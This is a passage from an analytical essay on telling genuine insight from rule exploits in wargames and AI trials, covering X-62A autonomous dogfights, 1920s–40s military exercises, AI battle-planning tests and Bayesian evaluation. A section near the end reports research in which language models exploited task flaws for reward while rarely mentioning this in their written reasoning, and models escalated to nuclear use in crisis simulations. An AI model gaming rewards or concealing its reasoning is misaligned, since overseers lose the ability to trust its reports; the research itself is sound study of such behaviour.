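The rules can't be the whole explanation, since the other programs had no such habits. Lockheed Martin had trained parts of its program to attack from any direction, including head-on, and that program also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. Heron's program still beat it 16–4 in the final. A Heron engineer quoted by Aviation Today (2020) credits smoother control. Heron's program adjusted the aircraft's controls only about 10 times a second, so it had to commit to a steady line of aim, while most rivals seemed to adjust theirs about 50 times a second.

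Banger also improved, surviving longer in each fight. In the last, he escaped the early head-on passes by manoeuvring out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning. But he had very little time to learn in five fights. A fairer test against informed opponents would let several pilots practise against the program for weeks and allow them to attack head-on too.

The simulator also affected the human side in other ways. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing programs, notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, so the result might have been different in a real aircraft. But the simulator spared Banger the prolonged 9-G turns of the final fight, which would have exhausted him in a real cockpit. We can't assume these effects cancel out.

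### What the X-62A has tested

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that a program can fly with safety pilots on board. In the first flights, in December 2022, the programs fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulation results but did not say what they were.

In September 2023, programs flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the programs off during the dogfights.

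These flights are good evidence that a program can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, but they barely test the attack that won in 2020. Under the 2020 formula, the part of a head-on pass beyond 2,000 feet accounts for only 16 per cent of the damage. Developers had also trained the new programs to obey the training rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), so the live trials excluded the behaviour an evaluator would want to see.

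The most useful detail comes from *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021 and supplied some of the programs. Crews had to stop a fight if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other or dropped below 10,000 feet. In early flights, pilots found the program too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed based on distance. Engineers added the limit, and the company reports that both precision and safety improved. This suggests that rushing in, which worked in the simulation, may make shooting less precise in the air. But the company sells this software and gives no figures.

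Live trials have artifacts too. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), its rulebook for air combat training, generally requires pilots to unload or lock their guns before they simulate firing them. Someone still has to calculate whether a shot would have hit, so a live dogfight can repeat the simulation's errors about the gun even though the flying is real.

The Air Force has not published who won. Officials told Defense One that they were withholding the scores for national security reasons (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test," but it is unclear whether he meant live fights or simulated ones. Shield AI mentions a kill rate of over 90 per cent when the program starts with the advantage, but this was a standard for deciding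 whether a program was ready to fly, not a result.

The information problem has received more attention since then. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot, points out that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative adversaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that in the earlier dogfights, human operators locked onto the target while the program flew. In April 2026, a program handled both the targeting and the flying, using live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

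A program can therefore find and approach a real aircraft without perfect information, but that is much easier than keeping the nose within one degree of a fighter that is trying to escape. The figure of 27 is a count of completed intercepts, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

In another project, in late 2025, programs flew the X-62A to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America describes a surprising left turn in which one program banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A real aircraft can evidently fly this manoeuvre, but the flights did not show whether it would defeat a real missile.

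Chinese military researchers have also reported a live win. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes their trial, in which a program outmanoeuvred a human in about 90 seconds. But both aircraft were small drones, and the human flew one from the ground, without the view and physical sensations that pilots have in a cockpit. The result may reflect the limits of remote control more than the program's ability in fighter combat.

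As of December 2026, the public doesn't know the score of the live dogfights, or whether a program could hold its aim using only its own sensors. The Air Force plans to finish installing a new radar on the X-62A by the end of the year and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. The Air Force is unlikely to let two crewed aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other, so evidence about the closest head-on attacks will probably have to come from better simulations or uncrewed aircraft.

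### Carrier raids on Panama and Pearl Harbor

War can test what safety rules forbid in exercises. Two of the best-known examples come from the years when the US Navy was learning to use aircraft carriers. Between 1923 and 1940, it held 21 large exercises called Fleet Problems, using real ships and aircraft, with umpires who decided the damage.

In January 1929, during Fleet Problem IX, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet with one cruiser as escort, approached Panama from the south and sent about 70 aircraft to attack the canal at dawn. The raid surprised the defenders and impressed senior officers. Popular accounts often leave out that the defenders "sank" the *Saratoga* three times later that day. The exercise supported the claim that a carrier could reach the canal, but not that it could escape. No enemy ever bombed the canal, so war did not test either claim.

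The raid on Pearl Harbor took place on Sunday, 7 February 1932. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell took the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* ahead of the slower ships and launched about 150 aircraft before dawn, again surprising the defenders. Some popular accounts say the umpires declared the raid a complete success, while others say they threw it out because attacking on a Sunday was unfair.

Albert Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010), a history based on the navy's records of the exercises, is a better guide than either story. The raid was part of a joint exercise with the army, held just before that year's Fleet Problem, so the umpires were judging the army's defence of Oahu as well as the navy's attack. Their often-quoted conclusion, that carriers attacking the island against strong air defences would risk damage and heavy losses of aircraft, neither endorses the raid nor cancels it.

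Nofi's account of the other exercises also makes it hard to believe that umpires routinely protected battleships by ruling against carriers. In 1930, for example, aircraft from the *Lexington* surprised the *Saratoga* and the smaller carrier *Langley*, and the umpires ruled both out of action.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 with six carriers and about 350 aircraft, and lost only 29 aircraft. These low losses are weak evidence against the umpires, who had been writing about an attack against strong air defences, because the Japanese destroyed many of the defending aircraft on the ground. The attack did confirm that carriers could approach Oahu unseen, as Yarnell had done in 1932 and the *Saratoga* had done in a 1938 exercise.

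The exercises gave much less evidence about the damage. Japan's torpedo bombers needed torpedoes modified for the shallow harbour, and the 1932 raid did not test such weapons. A better precedent for the sinkings was the British attack on the Italian fleet at Taranto in November 1940, when 21 aircraft from one carrier put three battleships out of action.

### Anti-tank guns in 1941

The US Army's manoeuvres of 1941 had the opposite outcome. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers took part in Louisiana and the Carolinas, and anti-tank guns appeared to stop large tank attacks. The army then created mobile anti-tank units called tank destroyers. Christopher Gabel's history of these units, *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (1985), describes the results of the manoeuvres.

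The umpires' rules helped the guns a great deal. A gun could knock out tanks from a distance, but tanks could generally put a gun out of action only by overrunning it. A tank crossing 1,000 yards of open ground at 15 miles an hour would take over two minutes, so a gun firing every 10 seconds would get about 13 shots before the tank could overrun it. In real combat, tanks could fire back, and infantry and artillery could attack the gun crew.

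The result also suited Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, whose headquarters directed the manoeuvres and who already believed that guns were a cheaper answer to tanks than more tanks. In December 1941 the army began forming tank destroyer battalions, whose doctrine was to wait in reserve and then rush to meet a massed tank attack.

Combat went differently. At El Guettar in Tunisia in March 1943, tank destroyers helped stop a German armoured division and destroyed about 30 tanks, but the battalion that did most of the fighting lost most of its own gun vehicles. The doctrine had largely ignored the fact that German tanks usually fought alongside infantry and artillery. American commanders soon split up the battalions to support their infantry, and the army abolished the force shortly after the war.

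Some of the ideas behind the tank destroyers may still have been sound rather than artifacts of the umpiring. Germany seldom sent massed tanks against American troops after 1943, so the doctrine rarely faced the attack it was meant for. The first battalions also fought in improvised vehicles with thin armour, and their later, better-armed vehicles destroyed many tanks. The war gave much clearer evidence against the umpires' rule that tanks had to drive over a gun to silence it. The army could have checked that rule on a firing range in 1941.

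### The convoy games in Liverpool

The Western Approaches Tactical Unit was a small British naval unit that used games to work out how to fight German submarines. Captain Gilbert Roberts set it up in Liverpool in early 1942, and most of its staff were young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service. They played out convoy battles on a large floor, with the officers playing escort commanders standing behind screens. These officers could see only what they would have seen at sea, so their tactics could not depend on perfect information, as those of Heron's program did.

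Roberts began with reports of real attacks. Escort commanders commonly assumed that submarines fired from outside a convoy. When Roberts and his staff plotted the sinkings, the times and positions fit better with submarines slipping in among the merchant ships on the surface at night, probably from behind. The record of the German commander Otto Kretschmer also supported this, since he had attacked from inside convoys before the British captured him in 1941.

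The staff then devised a countermeasure called Raspberry. When a submarine torpedoed a ship at night, the escorts swept around and behind the convoy in a fixed pattern and fired illuminating shells. The shells were meant to make the submarine dive, because the escorts' detection gear had a better chance of finding it underwater. The navy adopted the tactic in 1942. Escort officers brought back reports from sea, and the unit revised its games and devised new tactics as the Germans changed theirs. By the end of the war, the unit had trained about 5,000 officers.

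This repeated checking against real battles makes the unit's tactics more credible than any single win in a game, but it is still hard to say how many submarines the tactics sank. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943 and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes, but by then the Allies also had better radar, more long-range aircraft, additional groups of escorts and decoded German messages. A historian could get closer to an answer by comparing night attacks from the same months in which similarly equipped escorts did and did not use Raspberry, although any difference might still be due to better training among the crews who used it.

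### Ukrainian drones in Estonia

Sometimes the war comes before the exercise. In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from NATO countries and their partners took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. Ukrainian drone operators were part of the opposing force. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in about half a day. One participant told the newspaper that NATO troops had walked around and parked vehicles without trying to hide them.

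The exercise and the Ukrainians' role in it are well documented, but the score comes mainly from participants, and its meaning is open to dispute. An evaluator would want to know what counted as a strike, whether NATO units could jam the drones, and whether they had orders to behave as they would in war. Troops in an exercise may leave vehicles in the open because nobody will die, or because the organisers want them to practise something else.

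The rule for counting strikes could greatly change the score. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. If each of the 47 reported strikes involved one such drone, and the umpires counted every launch as a hit, a realistic count would be 9 to 19 hits. If the umpires had already allowed for failures, the score would not need this correction.

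Drones have destroyed large numbers of vehicles in Ukraine, so the tactic hardly needs support from Hedgehog. The exercise is better evidence about the NATO units, which seem not to have adopted precautions that soldiers in Ukraine learned through heavy losses. The organisers could test how quickly the units learn by repeating the attack against them a few weeks later. If losses fell sharply, the first result would look more like an opponent exploit.

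### Why remembered cases mislead

People tend to remember exercises that seem to have predicted something. Suppose the 21 Fleet Problems each produced ten notable results, and each result had a 5 per cent chance of resembling some later battle by coincidence. About ten of the 210 results would then look prophetic even if the navy had learned nothing from the exercises.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said after the war that the Naval War College had gamed the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. His remark is good evidence that games can prepare officers for many possibilities, but much weaker evidence that any particular game was right, because officers who play enough different wars will eventually play something close to the real one.

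A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If a navy loses a harbour to a surprise raid in an exercise and then improves its patrols, an enemy may never attempt the raid, or may fail. Anyone who only compared the exercise's prediction with what happened would count it as a miss, even though the exercise helped prevent the loss.

Even a close match between a game and a later war may be weak evidence that the game calculated its result correctly, as with the warships sunk since the 2002 exercise. Surprise air attacks on fleets in harbour were already plausible after Taranto, so Pearl Harbor supports the umpires' damage calculations of the 1930s less than the resemblance suggests.

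It helps to write down what would count as confirmation before the outcome is known. For the X-62A's 2027 tests, an evaluator could record now that the case for Heron's tactic would be stronger if a program, using only its own sensors, kept its aim on an evading fighter for a full second at 2,000 feet. Another intercept of an aircraft that was not trying to escape would barely strengthen the case.

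## What experts and the strategist's own explanation can settle

Live trials are expensive and wars rarely test the same tactic, so people usually judge surprising wins by asking an expert or the winner. An officer who has commanded ships might say whether the attack looks realistic, and the winner might explain why the plan worked. Their answers can be very good evidence about some parts of a win and nearly worthless about others.

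### What experts can check

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only when the field is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of feedback. A tank officer whose vehicles have got stuck in mud has had that feedback about marshes, but no expert has had feedback on a strategy that no one has tried.

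In the marsh example, an engineer can say whether the ground will bear a 60-ton tank, and a supply officer can say how long the brigade's ammunition will last. Experts are also good at noticing delays that a game leaves out. A signals officer watching Millennium Challenge 2002 could have estimated how long Red's couriers needed to reach each unit. An experienced opponent will often see an obvious reply, such as posting a company with anti-tank missiles on the track.

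Experts do worse when they have to judge an unfamiliar idea as a whole. Commentators at first took move 37 for a mistake, for example. In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) describe a similar reaction at the US Navy's last Global War Game of the Cold War. The closing briefing predicted that the Soviet Union would collapse within five years and that Yugoslavia would then explode. Most players believed the first prediction but not the second, and both came true. However, people remember this briefing because it was right, and we don't know how many other strange predictions the players rightly dismissed.

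How strongly an expert's rejection counts as evidence depends on what the expert is judging, as some invented numbers show. Suppose experts reject 90 per cent of physically impossible plans and only 5 per cent of possible ones. A rejection is then 18 times as likely if the plan is impossible, so it raises the probability of impossibility from 50 to 95 per cent. Suppose instead that they judge whether a novel strategy would win a war, and they reject 80 per cent of the bad strategies and 60 per cent of the good ones because both look odd. A rejection then raises the probability that the strategy is bad from 50 to only 57 per cent.

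Evaluators should ask experts narrow questions and press them for reasons that can be checked, such as "a tank that heavy would sink there" rather than "it would never work."

The losing side's objections also need some care. Rubel notes that players tend to "fight the scenario", objecting to its story, structure or forces partly to protect themselves in case they lose. A complaint made before the decisive move is more convincing than the same complaint made afterwards. But players with a motive to complain can still be right, as Blue's air commanders were when they complained about the RAND simulation that underrated their aircraft at night.

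### When the result is the main reason to doubt the model

Experts who don't believe a result often blame the model, and they may have no evidence against it except the result itself. The sociologist Harry Collins used a dispute in physics to describe this circular reasoning in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 Joseph Weber reported that his large aluminium bars were detecting gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

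To decide who was right, the physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector gives the right answer, but the right answer depended on whether there were any waves strong enough to detect, and only a working detector could show that. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not end the dispute, and that physicists settled it partly by judging each other's competence and reputation.

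The philosopher Axel Gelfert later extended the argument to computer simulations, where the problem can be worse because there may be no real event to compare with the result. People who argue about the 2002 strike on Blue's fleet can easily fall into the same circular reasoning. Some sceptics distrust the simulation partly because a weak country sank a carrier in it, while some admirers think carriers are vulnerable because of that same result. Both rely on a prior belief about what would happen in a real battle.

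Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied to Collins that scientists can test an instrument on results that nobody disputes. Weber's critics sent pulses of energy into their own bar detectors and confirmed that the detectors registered them. They also found that Weber had reported simultaneous responses from his detector and another laboratory's when, because of a time-zone mix-up, the matching records were about four hours apart. A single wave could not have caused both responses, so the matches must have come from the analysis.

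An evaluator can run both kinds of check on a wargame's model. One is to have the model predict the outcome of missile firings that a navy has already carried out, which tests whether it gets known results right. The other is to give Red and Blue identical forces in mirror-image positions and have the computer play both sides the same way, which tests whether the model finds effects that aren't there. If Red wins 70 of 100 such games, something in the model favours Red, and the evaluator can establish this without any opinion about the disputed battle.

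Collins objected that the first kind of check assumes artificial pulses resemble gravitational waves closely enough, which was part of what the physicists were arguing about. Franklin pointed out that the critics had also analysed their data with Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. That is a good reply in Weber's case, but Collins's objection is stronger for wargames. A simulation that correctly predicts what one missile does to one alert ship may be badly wrong about 40 missiles fired at a fleet that isn't expecting them. The known cases have to resemble the disputed one in the ways that could affect the result.

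The cases must also be ones that the designers did not use to build the model. If designers adjust a simulation until it reproduces two historical battles, its success with those battles proves little. Testing it on a third battle that they did not use is a real check.

Franklin lists several other ways to tell a result from an artifact. Scientists can rule out other sources of error, change something and see whether the instrument responds as expected, or confirm the result with a different kind of instrument. The rule-removal test, varied assumptions and second models serve the same purposes in wargaming. None of these guarantees the right answer, but they give people who disagree about a result a shared way to investigate it.

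### Who benefits from the result

Rubel calls findings "whispers" if people easily ignore them because they are subtle or threatening. One of his examples is the Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s about relieving the Philippines. Japan had governed most of the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands since the First World War. A fleet sailing straight from Hawaii to Manila would have had to travel nearly 5,000 nautical miles past those islands, and might have arrived short of fuel with no safe place to repair its ships.

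This problem came up repeatedly in the games, but officers known as "thrusters", who favoured sailing directly to the Philippines, resisted the warning for years. They had a serious reason to hurry, because the garrison there would probably have had to surrender during a slow advance from island to island. The repeated results weren't decisive either, since games run by one college can repeat the same mistake. But staff officers could check the most important part of the warning without a game, by comparing the distance with the ships' range and the number of available docks.

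American forces took bases in all three island groups before returning to the Philippines in October 1944. This fits the advice drawn from the games, but the Americans never tried a direct voyage, so the war doesn't show that one would have failed.

The Global War Game of 2000 had the opposite problem, because its sponsors liked the result. The official report that December gave what Rubel calls "glowing endorsements" of fast, networked command. Rubel objects that the players acting as national leaders agreed to strike first far too readily. This is one observer's opinion, but it is specific enough to check. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before announcing a blockade. An evaluator could replay the 2000 game with a delay of a day or two before Blue's leaders approve an attack. If Blue then loses its advantage, the original result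 depended on unusually quick approval from those leaders as well as on fast networks.

Welcome results can also rest on numbers that nobody questions. Haffa and Patton, who had played in and assessed the services' large annual games, describe one in which the US Air Force tested a plan to halt an armoured invasion with a small force of fighters at primitive bases. The plan needed very effective anti-tank weapons, which transport aircraft had to deliver just in time. Earlier that year, RAND researchers had suggested that these weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised success against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The assessors used the higher figures anyway, and in the game the plan proved workable. If the weapons had been a third as effective, the fighters would have needed about three times as many, and the transport aircraft would have had to deliver them all.

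Each service also tends to protect its favourite equipment. According to Haffa and Patton, the navy's games rarely sank aircraft carriers but did shoot down B-2 bombers, and they modelled the B-2's stealth poorly. But Haffa worked for Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-2, Patton was a retired submarine officer, and their article recommends more attention to stealthy aircraft and submarines. They may well be right about the navy's games, but someone with no stake in bombers or submarines should check their account.

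Even a statement that a game succeeded can mislead. Weuve and colleagues define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine is sometimes a realistic objective. A game could meet that objective even if the doctrine were bad. The evaluator should find out what the sponsor wanted from the game before giving the sponsor's praise any weight.

Testimony can also be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found mostly loopholes. Agreement between rivals can be more convincing for a similar reason. Haffa and Patton report that army, navy and air force games all found that enemy missiles and air defences would severely limit American forces' access to a region. This agreement is more persuasive than agreement among three games by one service, because the services compete for money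 and favour different solutions. But all three may have used the same intelligence estimates, and each could use a dangerous enemy to justify its budget.

### Keeping reviewers honest

Rubel's main remedy is to have disinterested people analyse the game. He doubts sponsors can do this, and thinks hired contractors have an incentive to tell sponsors what they want to hear because they hope for more work. War colleges might do better, but only if their staff cannot be fired for uncomfortable results. He also wants the heads of sponsoring organisations to hear the findings directly from the people who ran the game, before their own staff can soften them. Haffa and Patton suggest giving the same scenario to each service's war college and having another service, or a joint group, review the decisions.

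Reviewers who know that Red won will probably find Red's plan cleverer than it was, even if they are independent of the sponsor. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions and their outcomes to people. People rated a decision as better when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in both cases.

To avoid this, an evaluator can stop the record just before the decisive move and ask reviewers what they expect to happen. If most of them expect Red to win, the plan was less surprising than it seemed. If they expect the plan to fail, the evaluator can check each of their reasons. Control would have to choose reviewers who had not watched the game or heard about it.

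The reviewers also shouldn't know who proposed the plan. They may judge a famous general's idea more generously than a lieutenant's, and a program's idea more harshly or with more admiration. An assistant can rewrite all the plans in the same format and mix the surprising one with several ordinary ones. This won't always work, since reviewers may recognise someone's habits, but it is better than showing them the name.

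Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents another kind of bias. Before the 2000 game, the sponsor could have specified that fast command would count as valuable only if Blue also did better when its political leaders took a realistic amount of time to decide. People are less likely to think of such a condition after a big win, and more likely to resent it.

Organisations can also measure how good their reviewers are. In 2010, a few physicists looking for gravitational waves tested their colleagues by secretly adding a fake signal to the detectors' data. The team found it and drafted a paper about it before learning that it was fake. A war college could plant errors in the records of old games, such as a wrong line in a combat table, and count how many its reviewers catch.

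Suppose half of all surprising wins depend on an error, and reviewers never report an error that isn't there. If they catch 80 per cent of the planted errors and find nothing wrong with a real game, the probability that its win depends on an error falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If they catch only 20 per cent, it falls to 44 per cent, so their approval is weak evidence that the win is sound. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case even the better reviewers' approval would be somewhat weaker evidence.

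### Grading battle plans by machines

The US Air Force recently had to decide how to grade plans that software produced in seconds. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments compared people's plans with those of AI tools. In 2025, six companies and one military team built tools for each of the second and third experiments.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, tested AI tools for choosing weapons for targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds while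 people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that might block its view.

According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle rather than blatant, so catching them takes more expertise. There are also many plans to check, since two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of every 300 plans would be bad, and an officer who spent a minute on each plan would need five hours to check all 300. An officer who looked only at the most surprising plan might have less than a 70 per cent chance of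 finding a valid one, because a plan can be surprising simply by ignoring the weather.

The Department of War adds that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure from 70 per cent to over 90, so most of the errors in that case seem to have had one cause. An evaluator who finds a mistake in one machine-made plan should check all the others for it before treating the plans' agreement as evidence.

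In the third experiment, later that year, people and machines produced complete courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools could finish in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

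Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons to be cautious about that comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but not the space, cyber or naval parts of the scenario, and one had only two years' training. The data were also unfamiliar, because the experiment used unclassified substitutes for the real figures. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could use them.

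The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Suppose seven tools each produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and graders marked 30 plans from each. The best tool would typically score about 90 per cent by luck alone. Luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48. Still, it would be fairer to retest the best tool on new problems and compare it with the best human crew on familiar ones.

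Henley does not say who marked the plans, what made a plan tactically valid, or whether the graders knew which plans came from machines. If the graders judged validity by current doctrine, they might have failed an unusual plan that would have worked and passed a conventional one that an enemy would easily have beaten. A high score would then show that a tool rarely makes mistakes that experts recognise, which is useful in a planning assistant but is weak evidence of whether a surprising plan would win.

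We also can't tell whether the tools had stopped making the error with the clouds. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus of the experiment, while SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* calls it a key focus. Either way, closing an airfield doesn't test whether a tool accounts for cloud blocking an infrared weapon's view.

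In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of AI tools. One identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote the plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes an officer whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Accuracy matters more in such a chain, because if each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and none corrects the others, only about 73 per cent of the final plans will be free of errors.

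*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that Ohlund wants future experiments to pose problems that have no perfect answer. Graders could not simply mark the resulting plans valid or invalid, so someone would have to play them against an opponent. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who heads Air Force studies and analysis, plans to use the same AI tools for both Blue and Red. The two sides could then share a blind spot, like the one self-play apparently gave KataGo. Niewood also said that the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war in its games, and suggested that AI imitations of commanders might help.

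### Asking the winner

If graders can't agree about a surprising plan, they can ask its author why it should work. A human commander can answer follow-up questions, and orders written before the battle may confirm the answers. Van Riper said he struck first because he expected an attack at Blue's deadline. That explanation fits the message he had received and the rehearsal he had held the day before. It would be less convincing if he had first mentioned the deadline years later.

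But people are often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position. A commander might likewise give a thoughtful reason for a choice that came from habit.

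Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a commander's private notes. Researchers at Anthropic tested how much this reasoning reveals about what influenced the answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

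The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them score highly without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of their explanations. Finding no sign of a rule exploit in a model's reasoning is therefore very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

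Other results are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues gave models no hints and checked whether they contradicted themselves, for example by answering yes both when asked if one thing is larger than another and when asked if it is smaller. GPT-4o mini justified contradictory answers for 13 per cent of the question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did so for 0.04 per cent. The evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that required real calculation, and the models almost always wrote the calculation out. This is probably because a model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, although it can use a simpler hint, such as a professor's opinion, that way.

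The model's notes on a battle plan will probably show how it worked out fuel and timing, because those calculations are long. They may not show that it chose to attack on the last turn because the game would end before anyone could retaliate, since noticing that takes only a moment. These results all come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be different for the models of December 2026.

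In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played simulated nuclear crises against one another. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models wrote long and often sophisticated justifications for their choices. However, there were only 21 games, and without human players for comparison, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the rules.

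For an evaluator, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 was cautious and won none of its open-ended games, but escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games with a known final turn. The comparison suggests that those wins depended on the deadline, however well GPT-5.2 explained them. Some real crises have deadlines, but real countries still exist the day after, so the escalation could be the same artifact that Rubel saw in human players who took risks because nothing came after the last move.

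Payne's design also recorded the models' forecasts before their opponents moved, so anyone can check them. An evaluator can likewise test what any explanation predicts, whether it comes from a person or a program and whether or not it is sincere. Suppose Red's commander says a missile attack worked because all 40 missiles arrived within a minute and overwhelmed the ships' defences. If that is right, the same missiles should do much less damage when they arrive over an hour, and the attack should still work if each launcher has only a realistic number of missiles. If the attack wins just as often when the missiles arrive slowly, the commander was wrong about why it worked, though the plan may still be good for some other reason.

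The best predictions to check are those on which the rival explanations disagree. Suppose a sceptic says that Red won only because its launchers never ran out of missiles. With limited missiles, the attack should still win about 80 per cent of the time if the commander is right, but only about 10 per cent if the sceptic is right. A win in one new game with that limit would raise the probability of the commander's explanation from 50 to 89 per cent, because the win would be eight times as probable under that explanation as under the sceptic's.

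## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

After running several tests, an evaluator has to combine the results into one judgement. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two explanations. If the odds of insight to rule exploit are 1 to 4, a rule exploit is four times as probable as insight. If these are the only possible explanations, the probability of insight is 20 per cent.

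### Working through one case

Suppose Red hides small attack drones in trucks, parks them near a Blue air base and launches them before dawn. The drones destroy the tanker aircraft that refuel Blue's fighters in the air, and Red wins the game. About one in five of the surprising wins the evaluator has investigated turned out to be sound, so the odds that this one is sound start at 1 to 4. Winning doesn't change those odds, because sound plans and rule exploits both usually win.

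The evaluator notices that the game's guards never search vehicles outside the fence, corrects this rule and replays the game. Red wins again. A win based on insight might survive such a test 80 per cent of the time, and one based on a rule exploit might survive 10 per cent of the time because the evaluator may have corrected the wrong rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, which raises the odds of insight from 1:4 to 2:1.

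A new Blue player then studies Red's plan for a week and still loses. Suppose an insight would survive a prepared opponent 60 per cent of the time and an exploit 30 per cent. The loss is then twice as likely if the plan is an insight, so the odds of insight double to 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance.

Failed tests also change the odds, some more than others. If Red had lost the replay with the corrected rule, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the odds would have fallen from 1:4 to 1:18. If Red had won that replay but lost to the prepared opponent, the odds would have fallen only from 2:1 to about 8:7, because good surprise attacks often fail against someone who expects them.

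The odds of 4 to 1 depend on the two tests having different weaknesses. Suppose the game lets drones navigate perfectly even when Blue jams their signals, and this was left uncorrected in both tests. An exploit that relied on perfect navigation would pass the replay and would probably beat the prepared opponent too. If exploits that passed the replay also beat the prepared opponent 60 per cent of the time, the ratio for the opponent test would be 1 and the odds would stay at 2 to 1. The evaluator should therefore estimate how often an exploit that passed the earlier tests would also pass the next one.

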